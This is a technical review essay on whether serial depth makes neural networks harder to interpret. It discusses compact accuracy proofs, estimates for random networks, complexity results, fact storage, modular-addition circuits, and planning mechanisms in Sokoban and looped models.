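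Serial depth makes approximate explanations less reliable when errors persist or grow from step to step. Researchers can test for this by slightly changing the activations at one step and measuring the difference several steps later. They also need to test the kinds of changes their own explanation introduces, because a network may damp random noise but amplify a particular systematic error.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

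Even when errors stay small in practice, it can be hard to prove that they must. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower limits on the models' accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers convert an explanation into a program that takes the model's weights and returns a guaranteed lower limit on its accuracy. A good explanation gives a limit close to the true accuracy after a short computation, while a poor one needs a longer computation or gives a limit too low to be useful.

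Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The average accuracy was 99.92%. The models pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copy whatever they attend to. The researchers tried 102 ways of proving a lower limit. Three of them show the trade-off:

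| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse the attending and copying parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation to skip further checks | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because a valid proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be stronger when the explanation fitted the model more closely. Gross and colleagues therefore propose using such proofs to grade explanations.

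When Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proofs further, they ran into compounding errors. The model's attention scores come from a product of four matrices. The product's largest component is about 620 times as large as the next, so replacing the whole product with this component causes only a small error. To avoid computing the product, they also tried replacing each of the four matrices with a simple approximation. Each replacement caused a small error, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

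Gross and colleagues call this kind of error structureless, meaning it has no known pattern they could use to rule out the worst case. A hundred errors of 0.01 can add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random. The researchers could multiply out the matrices to confirm that the errors mostly did not line up, but they had no shorter argument for it. They suspect that, for many networks, there is no short, human-readable explanation of why errors do not compound across layers.

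The experiment does not test that suspicion, because every model had one layer and the errors compounded across matrices within a single step. The difficulty also comes partly from demanding a guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing their method toward estimates that treat unexplained errors as random, which can be accurate without ruling out the worst case.

### Depth and width in random networks

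ARC has applied that approach to networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such a network without running it on any input. Their method, cumulant propagation, starts from the statistics of the inputs and calculates the statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. These include averages, covariances and, in versions that need more compute, measures of how far the activations depart from a bell curve. An exact calculation would need infinitely many of these measures, so the method drops those beyond a chosen order *K*, which adds some error at each layer.

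In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. For networks with *L* hidden layers of *n* neurons, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

*c*<sub>*K*</sub>(*L*/*n*)<sup>*K*</sup>

where *c*<sub>*K*</sub> depends only on *K*. With *K* = 3, doubling the number of layers multiplies this limit by eight, and doubling the width as well cancels the increase. If the conjecture is right, errors do grow with depth, but as a power of the number of layers and not exponentially.

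The blogger jamesrahenry entered an ARC competition to estimate the outputs of random networks. The post *predicting a network without running* compares two ways of doing this, a mechanistic method and sampling, across a grid of network depths and widths. At a width of 64, sampling became the better method beyond about 24 layers. At a width of 1,024, the mechanistic method was still ahead at 48 layers. The competition's own networks, with 32 layers of 256 neurons, were almost exactly at the point where the two methods tie.

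These results suggest that depth itself, rather than size, is an obstacle for the mechanistic method in these networks. Adding layers and widening them both add parameters, but only adding layers made the method less competitive. At a given depth, a wider network was easier to estimate than a narrow one, despite having many times as many parameters.

The accumulated error had some structure, however. jamesrahenry reports that two teams independently found that multiplying the standard formula's answer by about 0.992 improved their results threefold. Nobody has been able to derive this constant, but it helps on many different networks, which suggests that they share a systematic error that a better theory might remove.

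It is unknown whether the result extends to trained networks. The method works because the activations of a wide random network approximately follow a bell curve. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular departures from that curve much more important, and that estimation would then require advice about which ones to track. Even for random networks, matching sampling remains an open problem when depth grows in proportion to width. Random networks also have no algorithm to discover, so the method could not have relied on an invariant like the running maximum in AlgZoo.

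### One set of weights, several jobs

A third argument is that explanations may get longer with depth even in recurrent and looped networks, which reuse their weights and so ought to be easier to explain than networks with separate weights for each layer. A neuron's contribution depends on its inputs as well as its weights, and its inputs change from step to step. The training loss depends only on the final output, so nothing requires a neuron to play the same role throughout. An explanation may then have to describe a different role at each step.

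For example, the neurons in ARC's hand-built network for two numbers record the first number at the first step. At the second step, the same weights compare the two numbers. Someone who studied only the first step would conclude that the neurons store a number, and would miss the comparison. If the network read a third number, the weights would compute *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>0</sub>, which doesn't help find the second-largest.

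Sixteen ReLU neurons have 65,536 possible on-off patterns, and each pattern leaves a different part of the 256-weight matrix active. The same weights can therefore act as a different linear operation at each of ten steps.

But different roles may all follow from one rule. In the hand-built network, the running value is the first neuron's activation minus the second's, and every step subtracts the old running value from the new number. When the running value starts at zero, this rule produces the recording step, the comparison and the useless third result. Similarly, neuron 6 in the 432-parameter network leaves out a different number each time, but it is always the previous number.

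If the network and its input are small, the full list of neurons' roles has low Kolmogorov complexity, however many steps there are. But this short description may be little help to someone who wants to know what a neuron is for at step 80.

The argument's strength depends on how trained networks behave, which researchers can test. They could infer a neuron's role from the early steps, use it to predict the effect of patching that neuron at later steps, and check whether the predictions get worse. If the neuron's role depends on the step, the predictions would get worse even if every one about the early steps had been correct.

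### Questions that are provably hard

The remaining argument comes from complexity theory. If answering a question about a network takes more computation as the network gets deeper, then no method of explanation can make that question easy for all deep networks. The argument assumes that an explanation should answer the question, that the hardest cases are relevant to real networks, and that depth causes the difficulty. Results vary widely in how well they support these assumptions.

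Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied questions about a model's answer to a single input. Suppose a model rejects a loan application described by a list of yes-or-no features. The applicant might ask whether changing at most *k* features would reverse the decision, or whether some set of at most *k* features was enough to cause it. A regulator might fix some features and ask how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval. The table compares a linear model, which has no hidden layers, with an MLP:

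| Question | Linear model | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features reverse the answer? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some *k* or fewer features settle the answer? | Polynomial time | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| How many completions give a yes? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. Theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves NP-complete problems, and that the other two classes in the table are harder still.

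All the hardness results for MLPs hold for a small, fixed number of layers, and adding more layers does not move these questions into a harder class. To find an effect of depth, Barceló and colleagues turned to a finer theory, in which *k* stays small while the network grows. Trying every way of changing *k* of 1,000 features takes about 166 million runs of the network when *k* is 3, and about 10<sup>23</sup> when *k* is 10. The theory separates problems that have an algorithm avoiding this explosion from those that seem to have none, and sorts the latter into a hierarchy of levels.

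Barceló and colleagues used this theory to prove that the question about changing features is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The networks can have any number of neurons, so the difference comes from depth. The result assumes that the levels of the hierarchy are distinct, which nobody has proved, and that the number of digits in each weight grows at most logarithmically with the number of neurons. It covers only one of the three questions and does not separate networks of similar depth, such as 6 layers and 7. The question is already hard at 6 layers, and the theorem does not show how much longer it takes to answer at 36 layers in practice. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

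Interpretability researchers usually ask about a network's internal parts. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed the complexity of many such questions for MLPs. One problem is to find a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output when everything else is removed. This is NP-complete for a single input and Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete if the circuit has to work for every input. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-complete for a single input, and so is finding a small set that can control the output through activation patching.

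Depth does not cause this hardness. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding small circuits stays hard even when the network has few layers, few input and output neurons, and small weights. The total number of neurons could still grow, and each added neuron doubles the number of possible circuits. A computer could try all of the roughly one trillion subsets of 40 neurons, but not all the subsets of 400. Barceló and colleagues had studied, among other questions, how hard it is to find a small set of features that settles an answer. Adolfi and colleagues showed that this is hard even for networks with just one hidden layer.

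Slightly easier questions can be answered quickly. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would stop it from doing so. Researchers can find such a circuit by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, but the search takes polynomial time. Trained networks might also have structure that makes the harder searches feasible, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

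Long computations cause the hardness in a result about recurrent networks. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) considered networks of simple neurons that switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. They asked whether a chosen output neuron will ever switch on, given the network and its starting state. A computer can answer this in polynomial time if the connections contain no loops, by following the signal through the network once. Allowing loops makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even if each neuron has at most six connections and all the weights come from a small fixed set.

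A network of forty neurons has about a trillion possible states, and if it has loops, it may pass through a large share of them before the output neuron switches on. Sharma and Srivastava also proved that finding the smallest set of neurons that preserves the network's behaviour is at least as hard as telling whether the output ever switches on, because solving the first problem would also solve the second. In their result, a small network can be hard to understand because it can run for so many steps.

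However, the hardness depends on the number of steps having no practical limit. If a looped transformer always stops after eight loops, someone can run it and look at the output. Even a million steps would be slow but feasible to run. The theorem applies to questions about what a system will ever do, such as whether an agent left running indefinitely could reach a dangerous state.

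## Shallow computations that are hard to explain

Researchers have struggled to explain how networks recall stored facts, even though recall takes few steps. They have also had trouble explaining networks that replace a familiar step-by-step procedure with a shallow shortcut. This suggests that long chains of dependent steps are not the main obstacle to explaining a network.

### How a model recalls a fact

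Factual recall depends mainly on a transformer's MLP layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way they could store a fact, in which one neuron responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another represents "in San Francisco", and a single large weight connects the two. Trained models are more complicated. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms that each add to the right answer's score.

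Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to explain recall neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. For a name such as Michael Jordan, the model works in three stages:

1. Early attention layers copy the first name to the position of the surname and add the two together.
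2. Five MLP layers turn this sum into activations from which a probe can read the sport.
3. Later attention layers copy the sport to the end of the text, where it determines the next token.

The five MLP layers contain about 50,000 neurons. On a filtered list of athletes, they were enough to recall the right sport 86% of the time. The Google DeepMind team tested two hypotheses about how the layers do this.

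Experiments contradicted two predictions of the "single-step detokenization" hypothesis, under which each neuron recognises several full names and directly adds the known facts about those people to the residual stream. A neuron that responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Michael Duncan, but other neurons would outweigh the mistake. The hypothesis predicts that the MLP layers don't depend on one another's outputs, but cutting the connections between them made the model less accurate. It also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, but neurons that mattered for one fact about Jordan mostly didn't matter for others.

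Under the "hash and lookup" hypothesis, the early layers scramble each name so that it no longer resembles other names, even those that share a surname, and later layers look up the scrambled version. A probe should therefore do no better than guessing (33%) until the lookup begins. But the probe was already 50% accurate before the first of the five layers, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from there. The early layers did remove much of the resemblance between names that share a part, so a weaker version of the hypothesis may be true, but the team found it very hard to test.

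One neuron was more active for baseball players, and fixing it at its average activation made the model noticeably worse at recalling their sport. But it also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links" headings. The team essentially gave up after six or seven person-months. Gao and colleagues needed about one researcher-day for a circuit like the one that closes quotations, though they had trained their transformers to be sparse.

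Serial depth may have contributed to the difficulty, because the five layers built on one another's results. However, the team trained toy networks with only one or two MLP layers to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and these were no easier to interpret.

### Why a lookup may have no short explanation

In a later post in the series, Google DeepMind's researchers argue that the failure is unsurprising. When a network generalises, its activations can represent properties that many inputs share, such as an edge in an image. In pure memorisation, no shared property helps to predict the answer. For example, knowing one basketball player's team doesn't help to predict another's.

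The intermediate activations can then usefully represent only particular people. A neuron's activation might be 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on. Each neuron is a lookup table, and the network adds up thousands of these tables to get its answer. This description is exact, but it is much longer than the list of facts it is supposed to explain.

The argument applies fully only to unrelated facts. Most English nouns form their plural with "s", so a network can learn that rule and memorise exceptions such as "children". Recalling the athletes' sports did not rely purely on memorisation either, since the surname alone gave some indication of the sport. Researchers can hope to find the rules of thumb inside a network, but they would still have to list the exceptions in a table.

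The argument also does not show whether the method of storage has a short explanation. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) built MLP layers to hold chosen facts and showed that a modified transformer could use them to recall those facts with over 99% accuracy. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a formula for the weights of such a layer. The number of parameters the layer needs grows with the number of facts at the slowest rate information theory allows. Earlier explanations of storage in language models could not account for this rate. The formula and the table of facts together fully explain a layer built this way, but training might produce weights that follow a different scheme or no simple scheme.

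### How much a network can store

Researchers measure a model's storage capacity by training it on data with no pattern to learn. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings and calculated how many fewer bits it took to specify the strings using the trained model. The saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

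Experiments with invented facts give lower figures. Each person in Zhu and colleagues' biographies has about 47.6 bits of information, which takes up about 24 parameters at the 2 bits per parameter that their models stored. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on its larger sets of random facts. It also reports that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the model, but this result excludes the embedding table, which held 99% of the parameters in the largest test.

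In that test, a transformer with a single layer memorised all 49,920 facts, so recall can take very few serial steps. Adding layers at a fixed width increased capacity less than proportionally, although the deeper models might have stored more with longer training.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the overall range of storage capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter and uses this range to estimate the size of models whose parameter counts are secret. Capacity also depends on how developers train and store a model. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models that saw each fact 100 times, instead of 1,000, stored only 1 bit per parameter. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

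At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store about 42 million of these biographies. Reading them at one per second would take 16 months. Unlike the trace of a long computation, the biographies could not be generated by a short rule.

Real models store general patterns as well as unrelated facts. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace some of this detail with general patterns. A model's capacity is therefore an upper limit on the size of the table inside it.

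### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks that learn modular addition contain no large table of unrelated facts, but their method is still surprising. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock face, so with 12 numbers, 8 + 7 = 3. The familiar procedure is to start at 8 and count forward seven places. In 2023, Neel Nanda, who also worked on *Fact Finding*, and four colleagues discovered that a small transformer had learned to use angles instead. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this Fourier method the Clock. For 8 + 7, it works as follows:

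1. The embedding places the 12 numbers around a circle, 30° apart. The number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 7 is at 210°, with coordinates (−0.87, −0.5).
2. The network adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. It uses the identities cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* and sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*. The result is (0, 1), which is at 90°.
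3. Each possible answer gets a score equal to the cosine of its angle from this result. The number 3 is at 90° and scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

This takes the same number of steps however far a person would have to count, and the numbers the person would count through never appear in the network.

With more numbers on the circle, the neighbours' scores get closer to the correct answer's. Networks therefore use several circles that arrange the numbers differently. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add with 59 numbers. An answer that is wrong by one scores 0.95 on a circle where consecutive numbers are 3 places apart, but −0.24 on a circle where they are 17 places apart. Adding the scores from the different circles makes the correct answer stand out.

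The Clock relies on attention to multiply the coordinates. Zhong and colleagues held the attention constant in some of their networks to prevent this, and these networks learned a different method, the Pizza. The Pizza starts with the same circle but averages the two points. For 8 and 7, the average is (−0.68, −0.68). For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it is (0.68, 0.68). All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, though the averages can be on either side of the centre.

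Absolute values remove the difference between the two sides. If the average is (*x*, *y*), a simple version of the method computes a new point:

first coordinate = |*x*| − |*y*|

second coordinate = (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|) / √2

Both pairs give (0, 0.97), which points in the same direction as the Clock's answer. For other sums, the direction may be slightly off. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily, since |*x*| is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

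The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles mostly solves this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it was right 32.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

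The two methods give the same answers, so Zhong and colleagues had to look at the scores and the network's internals to tell them apart. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. But only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' methods for future study.

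### Shortcuts for automata

Shortcuts also exist outside arithmetic. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives its next state from its current state and the next input. The obvious way to simulate it is to update the state after each input. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can always simulate *T* such steps with a number of layers proportional to log *T*. The transformer combines the effects of neighbouring inputs, much as pointer doubling combines lookups.

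A transformer can simulate many automata with a fixed number of layers, because they break down into counters and resettable memory cells that it can simulate in parallel. Tracking arbitrary permutations of five items is an exception, and probably takes a number of layers that grows with the input length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into four classes. In the easiest class, inputs never overwrite a stored value, while the hardest allows any finite set of states and any update rule.

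One of the automata that Liu and colleagues studied is a walk along a corridor with a wall at each end. Suppose a walker starts at position 1, beside the left wall, and tries to go left and then right. The wall blocks the first move, so the walker ends at position 2, but adding up the moves gives position 1. A shortcut is to find the last time the walker was at a wall and add up only the moves since then. In a transformer trained on this task, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that picked out the most recent visit to a wall.

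They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate. They did not try to explain all the resulting networks, and in preliminary attempts they could interpret only "a small number of simple models".

The shortcuts were less reliable on unusual inputs. One task was to decide whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. The transformers seemed to count the 1s and then use an MLP layer to recognise whether the count was even. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the number of 1s in a sequence of 100 is usually between 40 and 60, so few training sequences have other counts. The transformers' accuracy fell on sequences with unusual counts, while a recurrent network's accuracy stayed perfect.

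A researcher who described such a transformer as a switch that flips at every 1 would correctly predict its answers on ordinary inputs but not its failures. They could predict both from an explanation of the shortcut.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how transformers track a row of three or five objects through 100 permutations. They trained models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families to output the arrangement after each permutation. Before examining the models, they worked out what probing and patching should show for each of several methods the models might be using.

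Two of these methods differ in what the network computes at each layer. For eight permutations, they work as follows:

| Layer | Step-by-step method | Associative method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrangement after two permutations | Combined effect of permutations 7 and 8 |
| 2 | Arrangement after three permutations | Combined effect of permutations 5 to 8 |
| 3 | Arrangement after four permutations | Combined effect of all eight |
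| 7 | Arrangement after all eight permutations | Nothing left to compute |

For the associative method, the table shows only the last position in the text, but the network combines other stretches of permutations at the same time. Li and colleagues found no sign of the step-by-step method in any model. In some models, each layer roughly doubled the length of the sequences that a probe could solve, which matches the associative method.

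The other models used a variant that first finds whether the final arrangement is an odd or even number of swaps from the original. For five objects, this rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements. The result depends on how many of the permutations are made of an odd number of swaps, and some attention heads in the early layers focused on those permutations. The models then used something like the associative method to choose among the remaining arrangements.

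The same kind of model could learn either method, depending only on the order of its training examples. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the odd-even variant if they started from random weights. Models with the purely associative method generally performed better on long sequences.

These explanations are incomplete. Li and colleagues note that any model using a given method must pass their tests, but that passing does not prove a model uses it. They also do not fully explain how the odd-even models combine the rest of the information. Models from different training runs represent that information differently, and the method seems brittle and may partly rely on memorisation.

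### Does less depth make a network less legible?

These results suggest that performing a serial task in fewer layers can make the computation harder to recognise. In a network that works step by step, researchers can look for each intermediate state in turn, as Sesodia and colleagues did for items on a cycle. An associative network computes the result of eight permutations without using the arrangements after five, six or seven, although it produces those elsewhere if it has to output them. A researcher who expected a single chain of states would misunderstand how the network works.

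However, unfamiliar methods also appear in recurrent networks. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one to add modulo 113 and found that it used the Fourier method, with six circles. The network was still at least 99.4% accurate with any one circle removed, but did no better than guessing with all six removed. This suggests that the method does not result only from the transformer's parallel design. But the recurrent network read three tokens, so it had too few steps to count forward one place at a time.

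Adding layers did not make Zhong and colleagues' networks more familiar. The share with circular embeddings fell from 34% with one layer to between 6% and 12% with two to four layers. The deeper networks also had more parameters, so depth may not be the cause. A network without circular embeddings could still have a simple explanation.

A better test would compare shallow and step-by-step solutions to the same task. Liu and colleagues trained some transformers to write out intermediate states and favour recent ones, which led them to learn the step-by-step solution. These models stayed accurate on longer sequences, but Liu and colleagues did not compare how much work it took to explain each kind of solution.

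People understood these shortcuts once someone had found them. The Clock can be described in three steps and the associative method in one sentence, and the associative method also shortens the trace. The difficulty in these cases is arguably in discovering the method. But a table of unrelated facts stays just as long after researchers discover how a network stores it.

The evidence for this reply is selective, because it comes mostly from tasks whose mathematics researchers already understood. Theorists had described the associative method before Li and colleagues found signs of it in language models. Many other networks remain unexplained, including most of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained. Much of ARC's largest AlgZoo network for finding the second-largest number is also unexplained. But researchers do not always need to know a method in advance. Zhong and colleagues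 worked out the Pizza method from a trained network, and nobody had described it before.

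## Networks trained to plan or to follow chains

Some trained networks work through a task in steps instead of taking a shortcut. Researchers have studied such networks on tasks with known rules, including a box-pushing puzzle, walks around a cycle and chess. They can use the rules to decide which intermediate states to look for inside the network. Finding those states gives the trace, but researchers still have to work out the step rule.

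### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes in an 8 × 8 playing area.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with 1.29 million parameters to play the game. Before each move, the network runs through the same three layers three times, for a total of nine layers in sequence. It also carries its activations from one move to the next, so a plan can develop over many moves. They rewarded it for placing boxes and finishing levels, but did not give it the rules or a method of planning.

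Giving this network six extra "thinking steps" on the starting position before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box to a target about four moves too early. The network also learned to gain time during play. Early in some levels, it walks the player in a circle without touching a box, even though every move slightly reduces its reward. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early detours.

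Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar network and asked whether it plans. They defined planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating their predicted consequences and acting on the result. For each square, they trained probes to read the direction in which a box would next leave it and the direction from which the player would next enter it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used only the activations for that square. When drawn on the board as arrows, the readings mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The arrows became more accurate over 15 extra passes through the layers.

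To test whether the network uses this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one, then added the probes' directions to the activations to make the network choose the longer route. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts for the player's route, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for a box's route. Random directions of the same size worked at most 34% of the time. On difficult standard levels, however, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could redirect a box in only 49% of attempts on average, even with a more precise method.

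These experiments recovered the plan but not the rule the network uses to build it. Bush and colleagues saw arrows grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, which resembles a search from both ends, but they did not trace this growth to the network's weights.

### How the plan grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the network's planning to its weights. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation per square. In 59 of these 96 channels, the activations encode parts of the plan. For example, high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box right from that square. Researchers can read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

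The network updates each square using small blocks of weights that cover the square and its neighbours. The same weights apply at every square and on every pass, and they build a plan as follows:

1. Weights that read the board activate squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each route by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue.
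3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The extension weights carry these back along the route, which erases its last few squares and lets another route grow.
4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared at once with similar activations, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active. Their 2024 study had found no sign that the network compares plans by value. In their later account, the network does compare plans, but square by square, without giving each plan an overall score.

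The account also predicts, surprisingly, that the network has no separate preference for short routes, because routes win by connecting first. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one.

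Experiments on the network show that these parts matter, but they do not measure what share of its behaviour the rule predicts. Erasing the memory in the 59 plan channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the box channels changed the next move as intended in 86% of cases. Blocking the negative activations stopped a route from being erased in 85% of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 49% in channels for the next ten or so moves.

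Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 channels. They also could not explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan. However, they found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting weights.

The rule stops working well on larger boards. The 2024 study replaced the network's fixed-size output stage so that the network could play on larger boards, and tested it on simple zig-zag mazes. It solved every maze up to 15 × 15 squares and failed on all larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. The 2025 study found that it failed because activations fade as a route gets longer.

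A simplified calculation shows how this happens. If each extension passes on 80% of the activation, only about 1% is left after 20 squares. With weights 1.2 times as strong, each extension passes on 96%, and 44% is left. With weights 1.4 times as strong, each passes on 112%, so activations grow. The real network behaved similarly. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 let it solve zig-zag mazes up to 25 × 25 and another level at 40 × 40. Multiplying them by 1.4 made its plan for the 40 × 40 level get stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board became chaotic.

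### Looping around a cycle

The looped models that Sesodia and colleagues trained on 16-item cycles are similar in size to the Sokoban network. Their main model has 3.22 million parameters in four layers, which it runs eight times. They also trained models that divide the same total of 32 layer applications differently, and used probes to find where each item on an eight-hop walk first became readable:

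| Layers in the block | Loops | Progress on an eight-hop walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per loop in most runs, finishing by loop 12 |
| 4 | 8 | About two loops for the first hop, then roughly one hop per loop |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops per loop |

The number of hops per loop therefore varies. With more loops and fewer layers in each, the models made fewer hops per loop, so each hop took three or four layer applications on average. Loops left over after a walk had finished added no hops.

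The items appeared in the order of the walk, which pointer doubling would not produce, because it skips most of them. When the target was 12 hops forward on a 16-item cycle, the model with 16 loops took all 12 hops, although going 4 hops back would have reached the same item.

Results varied between training runs, though. One run of the two-layer model answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, although probes never found the items at hops 2 to 7. The logit lens showed the walk in only one run of each model. Patching in activations from another forward pass on the same cycle worked well, as described earlier, but patching from a forward pass on a different cycle mostly failed. If the patched activations held only the current item, the model should have continued from that item along the cycle it was already following. It did so more often than chance in only one of the main model's five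 training runs, and in at most 19% of cases in that run. The activations probably also encode something about the cycle they came from.

The probes recovered much of the trace, but Sesodia and colleagues did not work out how four layers find the current item in a shuffled list and read off the next one. They also did not test whether running a trained model for extra loops would extend its walk. When they trained new models on cycles of 32 items, one of three runs solved walks of up to six hops, and the other two solved walks of at most one hop.

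### Chains longer than those in training

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied how looped transformers handle longer chains than they saw in training. Each prompt gave a starting entity and a list of relations, and every relation was a permutation of the entities. The models trained on lists of up to 11 relations and received feedback only on the final answer.

In a comparison of two existing designs, each with three layers, the models followed the chain in different ways. MR-Loop reads the input again on every loop and runs one loop per input token. It keeps the current entity at a fixed position at the end of the text. On each loop, attention moves one relation along the list, and the model applies that relation to the current entity. DR-Loop, which comes from *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, reads the input once, and its number of loops does not depend on the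 length of the list. Each intermediate entity appears at the position of the relation that produced it, so the computation moves along the text.

Liang and colleagues tested the two inputs to MR-Loop's step rule separately. When they replaced the current entity with one from another prompt, the model applied the original prompt's next relation to the new entity. When they changed the relation instead, the model applied the new relation to the original entity. Both results held at steps beyond the 11 used in training. They come closer to identifying a step rule than Sesodia and colleagues' results do, but they still don't show how the weights carry out each relation.

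The models also keep track of which information is ready for use. In MR-Loop, the activations for a relation change once the model has applied it. Giving an unused relation the activations of a used one made the model skip it, and accuracy on that hop fell to 9.4%. Adding back the average difference between unused and used relations restored accuracy to 93.8%. Liang and colleagues had measured this difference at positions 5 to 11 but tested it at position 14, so at least this part of the mechanism kept the same role at later steps.

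DR-Loop similarly distinguishes entities it has just computed from older ones. The logit lens could still identify one older entity 97% of the time, but that entity's score for producing the correct next entity had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding the average difference between new and old entities raised the score to 0.70. A researcher who could read the right entity from the activations might therefore wrongly assume that the model could still use it.

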